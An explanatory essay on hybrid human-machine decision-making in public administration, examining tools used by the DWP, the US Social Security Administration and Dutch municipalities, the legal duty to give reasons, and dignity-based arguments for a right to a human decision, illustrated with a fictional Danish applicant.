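# Human-machine decision-making in public administration: does it keep the human standard?

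## What is a hybrid decision model, and where do public authorities use one?

In a hybrid decision model, an automated system contributes to an administrative decision and a human official makes or signs it. An administrative decision is a public authority's binding decision on one person's rights or duties, such as granting a benefit or refusing a permit. The system may do as little as sort the incoming post or as much as write the first draft of the decision, and the official does the rest.

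When an official decides a case, administrative law requires reasons that the person affected can understand and contest, attention to the individual case, and someone who is accountable for the result. Together these requirements make up the human standard. The standard can mean that the justification is as good as a human's would have to be, or that a human has actually judged the case. The difference matters when a machine is involved, because a decision can meet the standard in one sense but not the other. If an official signs a flawless machine draft without reading it, the justification is good enough but no human has judged the case. The reverse is true if an official considers a file for an hour and then writes two vague lines.

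Parent A is a fictional applicant modelled on real Danish casework, who looks after an ill child at home and asks the municipality for compensation for lost earnings. Danish law requires municipalities to pay this compensation to people who maintain a child under 18 at home, if the child's physical or mental function is substantially and permanently impaired or the child has a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". Home care must also be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and it must be most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. The municipality refuses because it considers the illness not serious within the meaning of the statute.

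A clerk could settle part of this case from a database, such as the child's age, but not how ill a child must be to count as seriously ill, or whether a parent is the most expedient carer. Discretion is the freedom the law gives an official to weigh the circumstances and choose between lawful outcomes. Some lawyers would distinguish it from interpreting a vague word like "serious", but both pose much the same difficulty for a machine, because the answer depends on the particular child and household, and two competent officials may disagree.

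A rule-based program applies conditions written in advance. For example, it may advise payment if the child is under 18, the file contains a medical certificate, and the diagnosis is on a list. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone reading the rules can trace which condition failed. But someone has to draw up the list of diagnoses beforehand, so the lawyers and programmers who write the rules judge what counts as "serious", instead of the caseworker.

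A statistical scoring model uses the features and outcomes of past cases to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new one. It might give Parent A's application a 30 per cent chance of success. That number summarises how similar applications ended. It is not a legal reason for refusal, because no statute lets a municipality refuse someone on the basis that similar applicants usually fail.

Large language models are also statistical, but developers train them on vast amounts of text, so they can process ordinary prose. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, from models that classify or predict. A generative model could write Parent A's refusal letter, including paragraphs that look like legal reasoning. Other language models only convert a phrase into a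 list of numbers, so that a program can find phrases with a similar meaning.

### Where the machine enters a case

The earliest stage at which authorities use algorithms is the selection of cases for scrutiny. The digital-rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) looked at the ten largest Dutch municipalities and found that most of their algorithms are used to identify rule-breaking. Rotterdam, for example, used an algorithm to help pick benefit recipients for re-examination until early 2022. Officials still carry out the whole investigation and make the whole decision, but only in the cases the system selects.

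Scoring a person goes a step further, and a great deal depends on who sees the score. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which decides claims for disability benefits, built a model to estimate the probability that a pending claim would end in an award. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, identify it as a naive Bayes model, a simple technique that treats each feature of a file as independent of the others:

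P(award | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(award) × P(x₁ | award) × … × P(xₙ | award)

Each x is one item of data about the case. The model multiplies the overall frequency of awards by the frequency of each x among past awards, and compares the product with the same calculation for claims that failed. SSA hid the result from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing them, and used it only to move likely awards up the queue. That was prudent, because the model marked about 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, while 2.5 to 3 per cent of decisions were fully favourable. An error of that size is tolerable when ordering a queue, but would be much less so if adjudicators saw the prediction while deciding the claim.

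When a system makes a recommendation, the official starts with a proposed answer to the very question they must decide by law. They still make the final decision, and can either follow the proposal or override it by deciding differently.

Drafting tools change officials' work again, from writing reasons to checking them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses machine learning to fill in parts of draft memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Writing a memo by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes. The department stresses that the tool "does not make any decisions about the claims". That is formally true, but the memo can matter a good deal to a claim that rests on exposure. In the Netherlands, around 80 municipalities use a system that helps staff decide benefit applications and also produces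 the documents, according to the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain* entry of April 2024. Officials can also use machines to draft without the authority's knowledge. Mikalef and colleagues found civil servants using commercial generative tools for drafting and summarising, often outside official channels.

The official can also draft the decision first and have the machine check it. The official then still decides every element and chooses whether to act on an alert.

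### Four systems

Nobody has a complete list of such tools. UK central government departments have had to publish records of theirs since February 2024, but only 47 records had appeared a year later, according to *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly.

One of those records concerns Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people whose disability or health condition limits how much they can work. Claimants type their medical conditions into a free-text box, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has to match what they type to its own list. From July 2020 a program did this by comparing spellings, and got 35 per cent right. Slides by Lianne Anderton, a delivery lead at the department, show it matching "complex PTSD" to coma and a torn rotator cuff to termination of pregnancy.

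DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes the replacement, a small language model that does not generate text. The model turns the claimant's phrase into 384 numbers, and the program finds the nearest condition on the list and returns its code. An automated process registers the claim under that code. An agent reviews the case only after this, checks the code and the medical evidence, and decides whether to award the benefit.

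DWP reports 87 per cent accuracy on 360 real entries. The same record also gives a monthly average of 91.4 per cent but notes that a planned check of live matches is still outstanding, so the basis for the higher figure is unclear. Anderton puts the volume at 15,000 cases in ten days. If 13 per cent of those matches were wrong, nearly 2,000 claims would enter the system under the wrong condition, and an agent would have to notice each error.

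DWP lists the risk that human review "is not meaningful", and responds that it trains staff to check the match and "not simply accept" it. The department foresaw this risk but did not report it as a finding about what agents do, and the record contains no figure for how often they correct the new model. Computer Weekly describes the risk as rubber-stamping through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. If agents did accept matches without checking them, the result might legally count as a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement, whatever the formal procedure. DWP's wording is unclear about who decides. It writes that the tool "does not make a decision", but in the next sentence refers to an eligibility decision made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". The tool was in production and ran every weekday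 as of February 2025, when DWP published the record.

SSA's Insight software checks draft disability decisions. A staff member writes a decision, clicks a button and receives alerts about roughly 30 kinds of possible defects. Glaze and colleagues explain that Insight extracts the findings and rationale from the text, retrieves data about the claimant from the agency's case systems, and applies fixed rules and machine learning to both. For example, if the draft cites a regulation that depends on age, the program can compare it with the claimant's date of birth. It does not suggest how to fix a defect, and the interface reminds staff that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019), analysts at the appeal stage run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued, then recommend whether to affirm, modify, reverse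 or send back the case.

SSA's internal studies link Insight to better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues concede that formal evaluation has been limited. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that some users complained of inaccurate flags and that the agency was not regularly tracking whether the tool met its goals. Appeals staff have had Insight since late 2017 and hearings staff since late 2018. The US government's data catalogue has a record for the tool, *INSIGHT*, with an update dated March 2025. The agency's current web page on AI, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to an inventory of uses but does not itself name Insight. It is therefore plausible, but unconfirmed, that SSA still uses the tool in 2026.

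Avola is a Dutch tool that recommends outcomes for social assistance claims. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is a rule engine that encodes the written law on eligibility, and that legal experts validate the encoding. The caseworker receives a report with advice on whether the applicant has a right to benefits, how the rules apply to the applicant's data, and which data were decisive. The caseworker then decides and may deviate from the advice, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*. Avola's report is already close to a legal explanation, which gives the reasons that connect the facts of a case to the law. A causal explanation instead describes the inner process, in a brain or a program, that produced the decision.

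According to Rotterdam's entry, incorrect advice can only result from incorrect information. De Troya and colleagues had access to a less reassuring document, the human-rights impact assessment of Avola in a Dutch municipality they do not name. Asked which error metrics it used, the municipality had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without counting its errors, it had no basis for calling them marginal. Avola is still spreading. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022, and the Leiden region gives August 2025 as its start date in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*. The 2026 study also records it as in use.

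Public authorities also use generative models on individual files, at least at the margins of the decision. In the same slides, Anderton describes a DWP system in which large language models process about 22,000 handwritten and typed letters a day to pick out claimants who may be vulnerable and need help quickly. She does not say what staff do with a flagged letter. They probably use the flag as case managers do with a related DWP tool, which flags online messages from claimants that may be urgent, to decide what to answer first. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* notes that the department considered large language models for that tool but does not currently use them. In such an arrangement, the model selects the letters that look urgent and officials decide everything else, but an urgent letter that the model misses stays in the ordinary pile. Anderton marks the letter-reading system as live,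 but her slides are undated, so they are weak evidence that it still runs.

### Three worries

Objections to these arrangements mostly concern control, dignity or data. Objections about control concern who is responsible for the result. If Parent A's caseworker signs whatever the program recommends, a named official has issued the refusal, but perhaps nobody at the authority can explain why this illness is not serious. The authority then no longer controls the decision, even though it followed its procedure.

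The worry about dignity would remain even if every decision were correct. Parent A can tell an official what the nights are like, or why outside carers did not work out. A program has only the data entered in its fields, such as diagnosis, age and income. Critics fear that a person treated as a set of data points loses the chance to explain their situation to someone who can understand it.

Even a conscientious official can make a wrong decision when the data are bad. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which Avola applies the law correctly to outdated records, the caseworker trusts the advice because the tool merely implements the statute, and an eligible person goes without benefits. Models that learn from past decisions can also reproduce old mistakes and discrimination. If the authority then trains the next version on decisions that the current one helped to write,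 those mistakes can become more entrenched with each round.

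## What standard must a human official meet when deciding a case?

An official who rejects an application must give reasons, meaning the facts and the law on which the decision rests. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) compares this duty across European legal systems and traces it to the need to challenge decisions in court. Without reasons, the applicant cannot tell whether an appeal is worthwhile, and a judge cannot check whether the authority followed the law.

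The duty to give reasons also affects how the official works. To write down why an illness is not serious, a caseworker must check what the statute requires and what the doctor wrote, and may discover that the refusal is not justified. *KlarRet 17* (2021), a guide for municipal staff from Borgerrådgiveren, Copenhagen's citizens' adviser, states that the purpose of the rules is to make it more likely that decisions are correct and rest on an adequate basis. In the English case *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, which concerned a judge's reasons, the Court of Appeal observed that the requirement "concentrates the mind". If a tool drafts the reasons, Parent A can still challenge them, but the official may sign them without having thought the case through.

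### Who gets reasons, and how detailed must they be?

Denmark and Germany impose a general statutory duty to give reasons. Under section 22 of the Danish Public Administration Act, in force since 1987, a written decision must include reasons unless it gives the person everything they asked for. Section 23 lets someone who receives an oral refusal ask for written reasons. The German Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires reasons for written and electronic decisions, though textbooks generally describe decisions that do not harm the citizen as exempt.

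French law is narrower. Olsen and colleagues found that a 1979 statute and a 2016 administrative code mainly require reasons for unfavourable decisions, and that authorities can withhold reasons to protect interests such as national defence. The UK has no general common-law duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them for particular decisions, and judges increasingly imply a duty where fairness calls for it. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire* (2017), Lord Justice Elias thought the law was moving towards requiring reasons unless the authority could justify not giving them. Parent A could therefore demand reasons for a refusal in Denmark, Germany and France, and very probably in the UK.

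Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions, as part of the right to good administration. It binds the EU's institutions, while similar general principles bind member states when they implement EU law. Neither would normally bind a Danish municipality applying a Danish welfare statute.

Section 24 of the Danish act requires an authority's reasons to cite the specific provision it applied, not just the statute. The reasons must also state the facts that had considerable influence on the outcome and, if the authority exercised discretion, the main considerations that decided the matter. German law requires the essential facts and legal grounds, and an authority with discretion should also state the standard it uses in similar cases and explain any departure from it. The French code requires a written statement of the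 considerations of law and fact, and EU law requires much the same.

None of these systems sets a length for the reasons an authority must give. If Parent A had forgotten to enclose a doctor's certificate, one sentence would be enough, and Danish authorities may use standard phrases for common situations. But the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman, who examines complaints about public authorities, has criticised reasons that left out the decisive step. In one case, an authority refused artificial insemination to a couple with cerebral palsy without specifying why. The Ombudsman considered that it should have mentioned the condition and how it affected their ability to care for a child. In another, a municipality stopped a man's sickness compensation and cited a new statement from his doctor. The Ombudsman considered that it should have explained how the new statement differed from the old one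 and why the difference led to a refusal.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar minimum in *Hentrich v France* (1994), where it found the authority's reasons too brief and general for Mrs Hentrich to mount a proper challenge. But context can lower that minimum. In *Bamba* (2012), a lower court had found the reasons for an asset freeze insufficient, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted them because the applicant knew the political background reasonably well.

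Officials must meet a higher standard when they have more discretion. German lawyers take this view and EU law follows the same principle. It makes sense, because a citizen can check an age limit against the statute but cannot work out alone how an official weighed a prognosis. The effect on the person matters too, and UK law in particular is more likely to require reasons when a decision has severe consequences. Parent A's case calls for a high standard on both counts, since the word "serious" leaves the official considerable discretion and the household loses an income.

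### Hearing the person and considering the case

The official also has duties before giving reasons at the end of a case. Article 41 includes a right to be heard before an adverse decision and a right to see the file, as Galetta and Hofmann explain in *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023). Parent A needs both rights to correct an outdated hospital statement, because they must know that it is in the file and be able to respond before the municipality decides. *At skrive en afgørelse*, a handbook on writing decisions from Ankestyrelsen, the Danish social appeals board, gives the citizen's views their own section, alongside the rules and the guidance on how to appeal.

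An official with discretion must consider the individual case, because a hearing would be pointless if nothing Parent A said could change the outcome. The municipality may keep a list of diagnoses that normally qualify, but it cannot refuse someone just because their diagnosis is not on it. English lawyers call this kind of automatic refusal "fettering a discretion". Bell (2021) identifies a related principle in American administrative law, that agencies judge people individually by announced criteria, and argues that opaque correlations threaten it.

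EU law adds a duty of care, which requires the authority to base its decision on all the information that might affect the result. This is demanding when thousands of cases arrive at once. The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour of 2002, non-binding guidance for European Commission staff, therefore allows an institution to send standard replies if too many people are receiving similar decisions, but the institution must then give individual reasons to any citizen who expressly asks.

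### Two refusals to Parent A

The Ombudsman's sickness compensation case shows what a bad refusal looks like. Transferred to Parent A, it might read:

> We have considered your application for compensation for lost earnings under the Act on Social Services. On the basis of the new statement from the hospital, we find that the rules do not cover your child's illness. We therefore refuse your application.

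Parent A learns the result and the name of a statute, but not which condition failed or what in the hospital's statement counted against them. They could appeal, but would have to guess what to argue.

A sufficient refusal need not be much longer. The facts and the yardstick in this one are invented, and the section number is the one in force in 2019:

> We refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings under section 42(1) of the Act on Social Services. The provision requires a substantial and permanent impairment, or a serious, chronic or long-term illness. According to the hospital's statement of 4 May, your daughter has glandular fever, has no lasting impairment and should recover fully by August. We normally treat an illness as serious if the child needs regular hospital treatment or constant supervision, and as long-term if it is likely to last a year or more. Neither applies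 here, and the illness is not chronic. You told us that your daughter wakes several times a night and cannot be alone the next day. We have taken this into account, but the hospital expects these problems to pass within weeks and does not recommend constant supervision. The enclosed guidance explains how to appeal.

Parent A may still think this is wrong, but can now challenge the specific reasons. They can ask another doctor about the prognosis, argue that the standard for "serious" is too strict, or point out that the municipality has misunderstood what happens at night.

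### Legal and causal explanation

The longer letter does not describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and no court would ask for that. Olsen and colleagues base their argument on this, holding that the law requires a legal explanation rather than a causal one. Even a complete and accurate account of the caseworker's neurons would not help Parent A, because it would not show why the law permits the refusal. An authority also does not have to disclose the caseworker's training or life history, although both probably influenced the decision.

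They apply the same reasoning to a program. Its mathematical weights also belong to a causal explanation, and a printout of them would not help Parent A understand what "serious" means. If the law does not require an authority to explain the inner workings of a human decision, it should not require this for a machine-supported one. The authority should have to meet the existing standard, "neither strengthened nor loosened", and it remains fully responsible for the decision however it produced the draft. They compare the official to a professional translator who starts from Google Translate. The client cares whether the final translation is good, and the secrecy of Google's algorithm does not make the translation worse.

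The argument is persuasive against the view that publishing source code would satisfy the duty to give reasons, but it is less clear that the existing standard already settles the matter for machines. Olsen and colleagues cite the UK Supreme Court's statement in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on differences in procedure. But the court was comparing planning procedures run by people, so extending the statement to software is an inference. German law does distinguish between people and machines. It exempts decisions issued in large numbers or by automatic means from the duty to give reasons. Olsen and colleagues criticise this exemption because a computer can add standard reasons at no extra cost.

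Galetta and Hofmann argue that the reasons for a decision should also disclose that the authority used an automated system, which system it was and which databases it drew on, so that people can look out for the errors typical of automation. They acknowledge that general disclosure has limits. French law already gives people a right to information about the algorithm behind a decision, but Galetta and Hofmann consider the early experience unpromising, because the details of a system may do little to explain one person's case.

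*Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical official who refuses a benefit and, when asked why, describes only how she got her job, what powers she has and how carefully she avoids bias. All of that may be true and reassuring, but it does not explain why she refused the benefit.

Information about the data used in the particular case is more useful. If Parent A learns that the program took last year's hospital statement from a database, they can send in the new one. Section 24 already requires the municipality to state the facts that mattered, though not necessarily where it found them. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU bodies that use AI to inform decisions, similarly concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear. The EU's AI Act adds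 a separate right to an explanation for some decisions.

### Can reasons be true if they did not produce the outcome?

A learning algorithm may pick up legally irrelevant features from past cases, such as the applicant's gender or a distinctive use of punctuation in the case notes. Olsen and colleagues describe this danger themselves, and it creates the hardest problem for the argument.

Suppose a scoring model rates Parent A's application as unlikely to succeed, partly because of such a feature. A language model then receives the file and an instruction to draft a refusal, and it produces the longer letter above. The letter's facts are all correct, and it cites the correct provision, but the hospital's prognosis had nothing to do with the score. If the caseworker signs the letter without reading it, it contains a justification that someone could have given for the refusal but that nobody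 at the municipality relied on.

Danish law requires the reasons for a decision to be truthful, which Olsen and colleagues take to mean that they correctly state the grounds that "led to" it. Borgerrådgiveren likewise tells Copenhagen's staff to give a true and adequate account of the considerations that led to their decision, and warns that breaking the rules on reasons can make the decision invalid. This wording concerns how the decision was actually reached, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any legally sound justification will do, though it does not require a description of neurons or weights. On the most natural reading, a letter is untruthful if its reasons played no part in the outcome, even if each sentence in it is accurate. Galetta and Hofmann see the same risk in software that reconstructs a possible reason for another system's output, since the stated considerations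 may differ from the real ones.

The reasons in a decision letter are true if the official decided the case on them, whoever or whatever wrote the text. If a caseworker reads the file, weighs the prognosis and concludes that refusal is right, the prognosis did lead to the decision. Rule engines carry less risk of false reasons, because the conditions that produce their advice can also be the reasons in the letter. The risk is greatest when a statistical score comes first, a model adds the reasons later, and the official only signs.

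One way to check whether a stated reason is the real one is to see what happens when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the municipality refused Parent A because the illness was expected to be too short, and Parent A then sends a new hospital statement predicting two years of illness. If that was the real reason, the municipality now has to reconsider. If the system instead generates the same refusal with a new reason, the first letter probably left out the real ground.

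### Are human minds just as closed?

Defenders of opaque models can reply that human reasons are no more reliable, because officials also decide on instinct and may find respectable reasons afterwards. The universal inscrutability argument, as this is known, holds that if the brain is a black box too, an opaque algorithm creates no special difficulty.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject it. They agree that brain processes are beside the point, but argue that the law requires motivating reasons, which people can supply and inscrutable algorithms cannot. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person believes favours an action and acts on. For example, a lactose-intolerant person refuses a piece of cake because she believes it contains milk. She may be wrong about the milk, but that was still her reason, and she can say so. An inscrutable algorithm, which they define as one whose predictions people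 cannot independently verify, produces a result without any such reason. They do not object to models that people can interpret, and they accept that an inscrutable model's accuracy may sometimes be worth the loss of motivating reasons.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi find support in *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), a case about the US government's decision to put a citizenship question back into the census. The Supreme Court looked for the reasons that had actually persuaded the Secretary of Commerce, and sent the decision back because the official reason appeared contrived. Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit that the case also shows that humans give false reasons. They answer that occasionally being wrong or dishonest about one's reasons is different from having none that anyone can discover. American courts can look behind the official record if there is a strong showing of bad faith, and lawyers can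 criticise officials' reasoning because officials think much as lawyers do.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that administrative law requires an institution to justify its decision, not to disclose the personal motives of the official who handled the case. An official defending a refusal reconstructs the institution's reasons rather than their own. In their view, an AI system's lack of motives does not matter if it can produce justifications as good as a human's. They add that people tend to fit explanations to their own behaviour after the fact, which they consider one of the main reasons the law requires explanations that others can review.

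Parent A's refusal does belong to the municipality. A colleague can defend it after the original caseworker has left, and it makes no difference whether that caseworker was bored or ambitious. But the municipality's reasons have to come from somewhere, such as an official who weighed the prognosis or a guideline that the municipality adopted and applied. If the score came from one model and the letter from another, and nobody checked either, it is hard to see how the short prognosis was the municipality's reason before the letter existed. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also point out that complex bodies can have motivating reasons, so the question about the official's reasons applies to the institution too.

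The point about retrofitting is stronger as a warning about humans than as a defence of machines. If officials often rationalise, reviewers should be suspicious of all reasons, including those from a model that can write a convincing refusal for almost any file. A caseworker can at least answer questions about what they read and when. Their answers may be unreliable, but an appeal body can check them against the file. The appeal body could also question a language model about the letter, but the answers would be more generated text and would not show what drove the score.

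Olsen and colleagues write that machine-supported decisions must meet the human standard but need not improve on it, "however desirable this may be". They also acknowledge that purely human decision-making has weaknesses, which they want to overcome. The Ombudsman's cases show how thin officials' reasons can be. If an authority trains a drafting tool on vague refusals and checks only that the new ones are no worse, it will produce vague refusals faster. The benchmark therefore has to be what the law requires of officials, which is often more than they deliver.

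### Justified by human standards, or judged by a human

Part of the dispute arises because "human standard" has two meanings. Olsen and colleagues use it to mean the quality of the justification, so they regard rubber-stamping as a problem only if the machine's drafts are legally worse than human ones. Their proposed administrative Turing test compares the quality of the drafts by having a senior official choose between a human and a machine draft without knowing which is which.

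The other meaning is that a human has actually judged the case. This requires an official who knows the relevant facts, considers what Parent A said about the nights, and is willing to grant the application if the circumstances call for it. A better draft cannot replace such an official, just as a well-argued judgment would not be acceptable if the judge had never opened the file.

The two meanings require different evidence. An appeal board can test the justification by comparing the letter with the statute and the medical records. To find out whether anyone judged the case, the board has to know what the official read, how long they had and whether they could have decided otherwise. The duty to cite the law and the decisive facts mainly secures the justification. The right to be heard and the duty to consider the individual case developed with human officials in mind and seem to presuppose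 that one of them is paying attention, although a lawyer could argue that a sufficiently capable program also takes a statement into account. The Danish requirement of truth connects the two meanings. When one statistical model supplies the outcome and another model supplies the reasons, the letter can be truthful only if someone at the authority has considered those reasons and based the decision on them.

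## Can a decision prepared by a machine respect the dignity of the person it concerns?

Even if the refusal Parent A received is lawful and every sentence in it is true, Parent A may complain, on grounds of dignity, that nobody at the municipality made the effort to understand their situation.

Three versions of the case help test this complaint. The facts, the refusal and the wording of the letter are the same in each, and only the human's role differs.

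- The studied draft: a language model drafts the refusal. The caseworker spends an hour on the hospital statement and on Parent A's written description of the nights, remains free to grant the application, and signs.
- The one-minute confirmation: a scoring model gives the application a 30 per cent chance of success and proposes a refusal. The caseworker looks at the number and confirms within a minute.
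- The human appeal: a program refuses the application and sends the letter. No official looks at the case unless Parent A appeals. If they do, an official reads the file, talks to them and can reverse the refusal.

Strictly speaking, the first decision in the human appeal is solely automated.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for a tool that would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim for unemployment benefits. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation. The aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes, which would leave little time to check a transcript. If the referee disagreed with the recommendation, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. Claimants would have a hearing, but the person who signed the decision might know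 little of what they said and would have a reason to accept the recommendation.

### A person is not an object

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces the demand that the state treat people as individuals partly to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that one must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". He also cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state, in certain circumstances, to shoot down a hijacked aircraft. The court held that this would treat the people on board "as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights". The principle that the state may not turn a person into a mere object of its action is known as the object formula. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

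1. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
2. It does so if it disposes of their case in a way that nothing they think or say can affect.
3. Some machine-made decisions dispose of cases in this way.
4. The state must therefore not make such decisions.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which neither Kant nor the aircraft judgment establishes. The passengers would have been killed to save others, whereas Parent A loses income under a statute that applies to everyone and keeps the right to appeal. Kant's word "only" also matters, because a caseworker who uses a medical record to settle a claim can still take the patient seriously.

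The philosopher Edmund Pincoffs, whom Huq cites, argued that participation gives Kant's principle a definite content. On that reading, Parent A is more than an object as long as they can take part in the decision and affect it. This is more useful than a general appeal to dignity, because the word has several meanings. Huq mentions a survey that found five uses of it in US Supreme Court opinions, including equality, liberty and personal integrity. Rosen, a critic of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, argues that even the post-war agreement on dignity, in documents such as Germany's Basic Law, hid a disagreement that has since re-emerged. Anyone who claims that a machine offends Parent A's dignity therefore has to explain what the machine takes away from them.

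### Listening to the person's own account

Waldron (2009) approaches dignity through what legal procedures take for granted about people. He thinks it is probably a mistake to start from dignity as a moral idea that the law then borrows. Someone who argues a case can invite the tribunal to consider how their position fits the law as a whole. In his lectures *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, he says the law thereby treats people as "bearers of reason and intelligence", who can grasp why the state governs them as it does and relate this to their own purposes. In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), he adds that the law treats people as agents with a good sense of their own interests.

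One can build an argument about Parent A from Waldron's view, although he was not writing about machines. Parent A can understand the rules and knows things about their own life that are relevant to applying them. To respect Parent A, the municipality has to let them give their own account and answer it as an argument. A system limited to a few data fields cannot consider that account, so its decision fails to respect Parent A even if it is correct.

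When Parent A reports that their daughter wakes several times a night, they supply a fact, and a better form could have a field for it. But they might also argue that an illness which keeps a parent from work for months must be serious in the sense that matters to a law on lost earnings. This is an argument about the purpose of the statute, which a form cannot anticipate and a scoring model cannot assess.

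Language models have weakened this objection since Waldron gave his lectures. A model can process Parent A's letter and write a paragraph addressing the point about lost earnings, perhaps better than a tired caseworker would. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether something would still be missing if machines copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He contrasts law with surgery, where people accept a successful operation as an operation whether a human or a robot performed it. The authority of law may also depend on people deliberating and justifying themselves to one another. Avery leaves this question open, and he is concerned more with judicial opinions and statutes than with benefit letters.

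The question is still fair at the municipal level, because people who make an argument to an authority are trying to persuade someone who can act on it. If a model generates the reply and no official considers the argument, Parent A receives relevant text but has had no chance to persuade anyone with the power to pay the compensation.

### Could the decider be in Parent A's place?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, seek a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. They expect the usual defence, that human intuition catches errors machines miss, to weaken as the technology improves. They argue instead from democratic equality. In a democracy, those who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind, so that the two sides could in some meaningful sense change places. A machine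 cannot change places with the person it judges, so they conclude that it should not judge, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example of reversible roles is the criminal jury, whose members could one day stand accused themselves. A caseworker is a salaried specialist, but could also have an ill child and apply under the same statute. The roles of caseworker and applicant are therefore reversible in roughly the same sense, although a municipal office is very different from a jury room.

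Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, if the aim is to stop deciders from being careless with other people's lives, strict audits and generous compensation for errors might work as well. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, by contrast, think reversibility has value apart from its effects, because a decider who knows "it could have been me" takes part in self-government, and an audit does not replace that.

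In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect the idea to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope for it cannot support a right. The argument from mercy also fits Parent A's case badly. Parent A is not asking the municipality to waive a punishment, and a caseworker who paid out of pity for an illness that the statute plainly excludes would break the law. The argument has more force in borderline cases, where an official who can imagine the nights may better understand why home care was necessary.

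### Judging a case on its own merits

Many calls for human involvement rest on the notion that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Spelled out for Parent A, the reasoning is:

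1. Justice to an individual requires an assessment of their case on its own merits.
2. A general rule applies criteria that someone fixed in advance, and a statistical model relies on what happened in other cases.
3. Neither is an assessment of this case on its own merits, but a human can make one.
4. Justice to an individual therefore requires human judgment.

The second premise is plainly true of the 30 per cent score, which describes other families. The argument's weak point is its claim that humans do anything different. A caseworker who thinks that glandular fever usually passes is generalising from other patients, and so is the hospital when it predicts recovery by August. Huq makes this objection and points out that a machine can receive individual evidence, while a human may rely on statistics. Nobody could decide Parent A's case without generalising. A more defensible version of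 the argument is that whoever decides must stay open to the possibility that this case is an exception for a reason nobody listed beforehand.

Huq also uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith to show what can be wrong with accurate statistical evidence. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out, but believes that the screen is blue because they know this. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable and true. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. The friend's belief is counterfactually sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would have been different if the facts had been different.

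Parent A's score resembles the owner's belief. If the daughter had been much sicker in a way the model's data did not record, the score would still have been 30 per cent. A caseworker who read the hospital statement would have noticed. Huq accepts that this sensitivity matters when the state establishes past facts to assign responsibility and deter others. He thinks it matters less for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and notes that governments mostly use machine learning to predict.

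But the municipality has to decide whether the illness is serious, not predict how the application will end. A model might predict well how long the illness will last, and the caseworker could use that prediction as one piece of medical evidence. The caseworker would still have to decide whether an illness of that length is serious enough.

### The case against a right to a human decision

Governments have endorsed a right to a human decision more readily than they have explained it. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed the right in some form. Shany (2023) examines how supporters have justified it so far and whether this matches how earlier human rights gained recognition. Huq asks the more basic question of whether any justification succeeds.

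Huq first narrows what a right to a human decision could mean. People choose the data and design and maintain the model, so every machine decision has some human element. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a human to step in after the machine has classified a particular person. Huq then considers whether accuracy, the person's own interests, the quality of the state's reasoning or the wider effects on society could justify such a right, and concludes that none of them supports a general one.

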